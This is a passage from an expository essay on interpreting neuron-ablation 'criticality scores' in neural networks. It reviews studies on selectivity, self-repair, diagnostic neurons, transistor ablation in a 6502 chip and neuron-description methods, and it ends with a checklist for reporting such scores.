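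The paper argues that a backup would stay at its resting level until the core's signal fell far enough, then switch on. But a straight-line response isn't enough to rule out a backup. In the two-neuron example, as one neuron's activation falls from 3 to 0, the effect of removing the other rises in a straight line from 0 to 3. Better evidence is that these units counteract the verdict in the intact model, where a backup that hadn't switched on would contribute nothing.

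Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the three models where the researchers measured it, on 50 pairs each. Rescaling also can't turn opposition into support, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number.

The base versions of the models showed the same responses, so the opposition comes from pretraining. The main opposing units compensated only partly for the intervention. They restored 6% to 11% of the margin it destroyed in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, and 11% to 27% in the base versions.

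The results for removing two core neurons together are mixed. The paper reports that, at low doses, disturbing both moved the later units by more than the sum of the separate effects. This was true in Mistral, but in Gemma the average response at dose −1 was 0.43 for both neurons together, slightly less than the sum of the separate responses (0.34 and 0.13). All the evidence on neurons comes from one true-or-false task, so it is too early to say that every case of self-repair works this way.

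If the account is right, it changes the meaning of some low scores. Suppose a core neuron directly adds 4 to the margin and a counterweight responds to it by subtracting 1. Removing the core neuron also removes that response, so the margin falls by 3. The ablation has correctly measured the neuron's net effect in the intact network, and the network has not repaired any damage. In the two-neuron example, by contrast, the network needs the neuron even though its score is zero.

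### What a low score supports

A low criticality score is evidence only that the network can do without this neuron on these inputs when all the other neurons are intact. The neuron may still be active and contribute to the answer, and removing it along with other low-scoring neurons may harm performance.

The last mistake is the most serious for anyone using the scores to shrink a model. In the two-neuron example, both neurons look safe to delete based on their scores, but deleting both destroys the output. Rescoring the network after the first deletion would prevent this, because the remaining neuron's score would then be 3. Rescoring after every deletion is impractical in a large model, but an engineer can delete neurons in small batches, test each batch as a group and recompute the scores before choosing the next.

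## From dependence to function

A criticality score measures dependence, meaning how much a readout changes when a neuron is removed. People who look for important neurons usually also want to know each neuron's selectivity (how strongly it favours one kind of input) and its function (what it computes and contributes while the network is intact).

A neuron's selectivity, the network's dependence on it, and its function are separate properties, even in very simple cases. A neuron that fires only on pictures of cats is highly selective, but if its output vector is zero, the network doesn't depend on it at all. A neuron that outputs 10 on every input isn't selective, yet zeroing it may do a lot of damage. Even selectivity and dependence together don't determine function. If a neuron fires only on cats and removing it makes the network misclassify them, it could work by raising the logit for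 "cat" or by lowering the logit for "dog".

### Selective neurons that the network hardly needs

Early work on image classifiers paid a lot of attention to highly selective units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested whether such units matter more than others. They trained a small network on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), an 11-layer network on small pictures in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. In the digit network, a unit was a single neuron. In the other two, it was a feature map, the output of one filter across the whole image. They measured selectivity as

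selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. The index runs from 0 to 1 in these networks because ReLU activations can't be negative. It doesn't carry over directly to the SwiGLU neurons of current language models: averages of 2 and −1.5 would give a selectivity of 7.

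Morcos and colleagues zeroed each unit and recorded the change in test loss. The rank correlation between selectivity and the increase in loss was 0.095 for the digits and −0.428 for CIFAR-10, so the more selective CIFAR-10 units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, too, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing others. The results were similar with mutual information in place of selectivity, which also measures how well a unit distinguishes several classes. They concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying a unit through the images that activate it most could mislead. But they had measured selectivity only for whole classes, and said it was unclear whether the result would hold for units selective for simpler features.

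They had also averaged the damage over all classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that this average can hide large losses in individual classes. One unit in their version of AlexNet, an older image classifier that they trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, fires on beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that fires on waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 50 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points.

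Zhou and colleagues therefore scored each unit by its largest drop in accuracy on any one class, a measure similar to the criticality score. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, ablating any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point, but for more than half of the units it lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. Selectivity predicted this largest drop well but didn't predict the drop in overall accuracy. The finding of Morcos and colleagues therefore stands, but it doesn't imply that selective units are unimportant.

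The largest accuracy drop across hundreds of classes needs to be tested against noise, as does a maximum over inputs. If removing a unit turned a random 5% of the answers in each class from right to wrong, and another 5% from wrong to right, the largest drop across 365 classes would be about 7 points with 200 test images per class, as in the places data. With 50 images per class, as in ImageNet, the largest drop across 1,000 classes would be about 14 points. The bed and waterfall results are well above this, but a largest drop of 10 points on ImageNet could be noise.

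### What removing a unit after training can't show

The network might not have needed a bed unit. As Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, ablation removes a unit from a network whose other weights developed with that unit present. Ablation therefore can't show whether the network had to learn selective units, or whether they are an advantage.

They answered those questions by adding a term to the usual training loss, −α times the average selectivity of the units, so that a negative α penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, they cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2 points. In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 points. Rewarding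 selectivity lowered accuracy in every model. They also found that the penalty suppressed selectivity more generally, rather than merely moving it from single units to combinations of units.

This is compatible with the results on beds and waterfalls. A network that has learned to recognise bedrooms with the help of a bed unit depends on that unit, even if the same architecture could have learned to do so without one. A criticality score applies only to the trained network in which it was measured.

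### Selectivity and strength

The selectivity index also ignores how strongly a unit fires. A unit with average activations of 0.03 and 0.01 scores 0.5, the same as a unit with averages of 3 and 1, but zeroing the weaker unit changes the next representation a hundred times less if the two units' output vectors are equally long. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, considered both selectivity and activation strength. For each class, they sorted each layer's units into a four-by-four grid by selectivity (here a simple difference between average activations) and by average activation over all images, with the same number of units in each cell. They zeroed one cell at a time and counted how many places the right class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

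They did this for 50 ImageNet classes in AlexNet and for eight classes in three other image classifiers. In all four networks, removing the cell with the most selective and most active units did the most damage. Few other cells mattered in AlexNet and VGG16, but several did in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2. The size of the effect varied a lot between classes. In one AlexNet layer, removing the top cell pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places, whereas "junco", a kind of bird, never fell by more than 60.

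Hayne and colleagues then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the class from the activations in one cell. The probes worked well both on units that favoured the class and on units that favoured everything else, but zeroing the second group had no effect on recognising the class. This is partly to be expected, because units that favour other classes are relatively inactive on pictures of juncos, so zeroing them changes little. Such units might still keep the network from labelling other birds as juncos. The experiment couldn't detect this because it measured damage only on pictures of the target class.

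### A neuron that signals a state without causing it

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) reports a more striking case in the last layer of GPT-2 small, which has 3,072 neurons. Across 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, seven of these neurons are active on most tokens. Another neuron, N2123, fires on 94.7% of tokens when none of the seven fires, but on only 0.5% when all seven do. None of 1,000 random choices of seven usually active neurons and one usually silent one showed such a large difference.

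N2123 also marks the tokens on which the layer matters most. Zeroing the layer's whole output raised perplexity by 43.3% on tokens where none of the seven neurons fired, and by 10.1% where all seven did. This correlation suggests that N2123 is important, and Balogh at first describes it as an "exception handler" that triggers the layer's full computation.

But zeroing N2123 alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, whichever of the seven neurons were firing. Forcing it on where it is normally silent had no measurable effect. Balogh concludes that the neuron is "diagnostic, not causal", like a display that shows the result of a vote. The architecture supports this conclusion, because neurons in the same layer don't feed into one another, so N2123 could not have triggered its neighbours. Later layers can't have compensated for the ablation, because N2123 is in the final layer.

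The evidence is still consistent with a high criticality score. A 0.1% change in perplexity is a change of 0.001 in the average loss. The group in which none of the seven neurons fired contains 11,351 tokens, so N2123 could raise the loss by 1 on eleven of them and stay within the limit. A maximum over tokens would reflect such an effect.

It is also unclear how common neurons like this are. Balogh didn't find the same clean pattern in GPT-2 medium or large, but the reported check for the medium model was again on neuron 2123 in layer 11. Neuron numbers don't correspond across separately trained models, and layer 11 is in the middle of the medium model.

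### Transistors that stop one game

The reverse error is to find a part that the system depends on and name it after whatever stopped working. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, demonstrated this error on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. They chose it because engineers understand it completely, so results can be checked against a known answer. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors, removed them one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still start each of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

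| Effect of removing the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| One or two games fail to start | 385 |

Some of the 385 transistors stopped exactly one game when disabled, presumably because that game relies on an operation that the other two don't use before they start. But these "Donkey Kong transistors" and "Space Invaders transistors" belong to circuits that do simple jobs such as adding binary digits. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would generalise to other games.

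The results in this case can pass the standard safeguards and still be misinterpreted. Removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong, and removing another stops only Pitfall, which is a double dissociation. The damage is also large and exactly repeatable, and it avoids the problems with noise and replacement values that affect language models. The games do depend on these transistors, but it is a mistake to describe a transistor's function in terms of the games, which are just the tests that the researchers happened to run.

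### What philosophers add

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes three conditions that mainstream theories place on representation. A pattern of activation represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, it influences behaviour in a way that is relevant to the task, and the system can misrepresent the feature. N2123 carries information about the other seven neurons but, as far as Balogh's tests show, does not influence behaviour. A "Donkey Kong transistor" influences whether the game starts but carries no information about which game it is.

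Ablation tests only for influence, and not always the relevant kind, because the replacement value can itself disrupt the model. Testing for misrepresentation instead requires switching the neuron on where the feature is absent and checking whether the model behaves as if the feature were present.

Millière and Buckner's main objection to ablation is that neural networks usually spread a concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts, so removing one neuron disturbs several concepts and removes none of them completely. They prefer interventions that edit the whole pattern of activations. One of these, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear probe to detect a concept, removes the information that the probe uses, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats. If the network then performs worse, it was probably using that concept.

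Another version of the method tests a more specific prediction. In one study, researchers altered the representation of a missing verb in BERT, an early language model, so that it wrongly marked the verb as inside or outside a relative clause. They then tested whether the model still chose correctly between the verb's singular and plural forms. Linguistic theory predicts that one edit should increase errors and the other should reduce them. Predicting both directions correctly is a harder test of a theory than predicting only that performance will fall.

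The objection is strong against the claim that a concept is located in one neuron, but weaker against the more modest claim that a neuron makes one identifiable contribution to something many neurons do together. How much neurons mix unrelated contributions is an empirical question, and the results from late 2026 described below suggest that they do so less than Millière and Buckner assumed.

### How better controls narrow the gap

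Jonas and Kording write that removing transistors could have given more meaningful results if they had been able to make the chip perform the same mathematical operation at every step. Suppose a transistor belongs to the circuit that carries a digit from one column to the next when adding numbers. A researcher could write short programs that add with a carry, add without one, or only copy data. If removing the transistor breaks every program that carries a digit and none of the others, "carrying" describes the transistor's job much better than "Donkey Kong" does.

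The same reasoning applies to the bed unit in a neural network. Removing the unit lowered accuracy most for youth hostels, but also for bedrooms and hotel rooms, and the pictures that activate it most strongly all contain beds. Together, these facts support describing it as a bed unit, even though "bed" is not one of the class names. The largest drop alone would suggest a youth hostel unit.

Even then, the description is only as reliable as the tests behind it. A unit that responds to pillows might show nearly the same pattern until someone tests it on a sofa with cushions. Knowing the mechanism helps rule out such alternatives. In the Sudoku model, for example, the weights showed that a neuron promotes filling a particular cell rather than working out the digit. Several similar tests exist for neurons in language models.

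### Varying the activation in steps

Suppose that zeroing either of two neurons lowers the right answer's margin by 2 logits, so zero ablation gives both the same score. Doubling the first neuron's activation raises the margin by 2, while doubling the second's lowers it by 2. The first neuron is evidence for the answer, in the sense that more activation means more support. The second supports the answer only when it stays near its usual value, and a large change in either direction lowers the margin.

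A neuron could also combine the two patterns. If moderate increases in its activation helped the right answer but large ones hurt it, a researcher who tested only zero and one very high value would see harm both times and miss the range in which the neuron helps.

Raising a neuron's activation also tests whether the neuron is enough to produce an effect, which removing it can't test. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) treat each neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". They found that adding neurons' output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained steering methods. They also used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword or similarity search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neither result shows that the model depends on these neurons, because other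 neurons could do the same work in normal use.

### Restoring a neuron from a written description

Tigges and colleagues tested whether a short description captures the firings that matter. AI agents experimented on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote a description of each. A second model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The researchers then replaced the real activations with these predictions and measured how much of the damage from ablation this repaired.

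On texts where a neuron is strongly active, the predictions undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. For example, if ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of that could be undone, the predictions would undo about 0.058. This result is more informative than a match between predicted and real activations because it weights errors by the harm they do. A description therefore scores poorly if it misses the few firings that matter, even though missing many weak ones lowers its score only a little.

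The same judge could tell texts that activate a neuron from random ones with 95% accuracy, but this is an easier test than it sounds. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge misclassifies 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. Fewer than 2% of the passages the judge picks out from ordinary text would activate the neuron.

Restoring the activations also leaves part of the function unexplained. The predictions replace only the neuron's activation, and the model still supplies the output vector and everything that later layers do with it. Predictions based on a description such as "fires on names of rivers" could undo all of the damage even if no one knew what the neuron adds when it fires. The test also can't assess a description of a neuron like N2123, because removing that neuron does no measurable damage.

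### Reading the output vector

What a neuron adds depends on its output vector, a list of thousands of numbers that no one can read directly. Shone and Dunlap translated these vectors into words with the J-lens, or Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how fast each number in one list changes as each number in another changes. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one matrix per layer, which can be used to read a direction at that layer as a list of words.

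They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The same neuron may well fire on unrelated inputs at different times, which is what most researchers meant by calling neurons polysemantic. For example, the neuron that adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel makes the same contribution on inputs that have little in common. This neuron also shows why the sign of the activation needs checking. It makes a real contribution only when its activation is negative, so it adds its output vector in reverse, and the words for the vector itself would describe the opposite of what it contributes.

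Cammarata gives an example in which a neuron's output helped explain its input. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have several unrelated jobs, but in many of those cases it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The analysis tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained, counting positive and negative activations separately. These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be for the audit to exclude it.

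The lens is an average, so it can miss what a vector does in an unusual context. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also report that gradients from some token positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, calculates a separate matrix for each group, and gives little weight to groups with poor results. A neuron may therefore have a function even when the lens gives no readable result for its output vector.

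### Tracing what drives a neuron and what uses it

The words that a vector promotes show what it could do, but later layers might not use it that way. In 2019, for example, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons for later neurons to read, and the circuit became the standard illustration of superposition. The interpretation changed once someone looked at what used the activations. Cammarata now reports that "nothing reads that combination" and regards the pattern as ordinary generalisation.

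Researchers can trace both what activates a neuron and what the neuron affects. Each earlier component adds a vector to the residual stream, and the dot product of that vector with the neuron's incoming weights gives the component's contribution to the neuron's input, ignoring normalisation. With incoming weights of (1, 2), a component that adds (0.5, 1) contributes 2.5. To trace the neuron's effects downstream, a researcher can remove its contribution from the input to one later component and leave it in place for all the others. If ablating the neuron everywhere lowers the margin by 3, and removing its contribution from only one attention head's input lowers the margin by 2.5, most of the effect seems to pass through that head, although the effects of separate paths needn't add up to the total.

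Arora and colleagues built an automated pipeline for tracing circuits through MLP neurons. Tigges and colleagues traced many cases per neuron and grouped them into "modes" by which other components were involved. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. Some also have rare modes, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. This matters for criticality scores because the input that produces the maximum may belong to a rare mode, and a researcher who names the neuron after that input could miss its usual function.

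### Predicting effects on new inputs

In most of these tests, the researcher sees the data before settling on an explanation, which makes it easy to find one that fits. A stricter test is to write down the predicted effects on new inputs before running the ablation. The hypothesis that a transistor is "for Donkey Kong" predicts nothing about a fourth game, whereas the hypothesis that it carries digits predicts that ablating it will break any game that has to carry a digit before it starts.

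A good prediction specifies which inputs ablation should affect, which it should not, and the direction of the change. It should also be more accurate than a simple baseline. The change at a neuron's own layer is always proportional to its activation, so someone who knows nothing about the neuron's function could predict larger effects wherever it fires more strongly. A hypothesis about function that predicts no better than this explains only when the neuron fires.

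The new inputs should include situations unlike the training data, for the reasons testingthewaters gives. Tigges and colleagues generated texts to activate neurons especially strongly, and these texts confirm that the descriptions are correct about what activates the neurons. To test function, a researcher would also have to ablate the neurons on those texts and compare the damage with a prediction. Tigges and colleagues' results also come from a single model, as inneratom-ai notes, so repeating the tests in other models would help show whether these methods work more widely.

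### Reporting a score

A reader can judge a criticality score properly if the report of it includes the following:

1. **The measurement.** Define the neuron, the token positions, the replacement value, the readout and the distance. Give the number of inputs and where they came from.
2. **The size of the effect.** Show the maximum beside the input that produced it, the rest of the distribution, and the maximum from a sham perturbation on the same inputs.
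3. **The specificity.** Give signed effects on the target task and on matched control tasks, with the same figures for neurons of similar strength in the same layer.
4. **The response.** Describe separately what activates the neuron, including inputs on which it fires and ablation does nothing.
5. **The function.** Say what the neuron appears to add and which later components use it. Include predictions made before ablation on new inputs, and count the failures too.
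6. **The wording.** Match the claim to the evidence. "Removing this neuron lowers the margin by up to 4 logits on two-digit addition, and by at most 0.3 on the control tasks" is a statement about dependence, and the first three items are enough to support it. "This neuron carries the tens digit" is a statement about function and needs the fifth.
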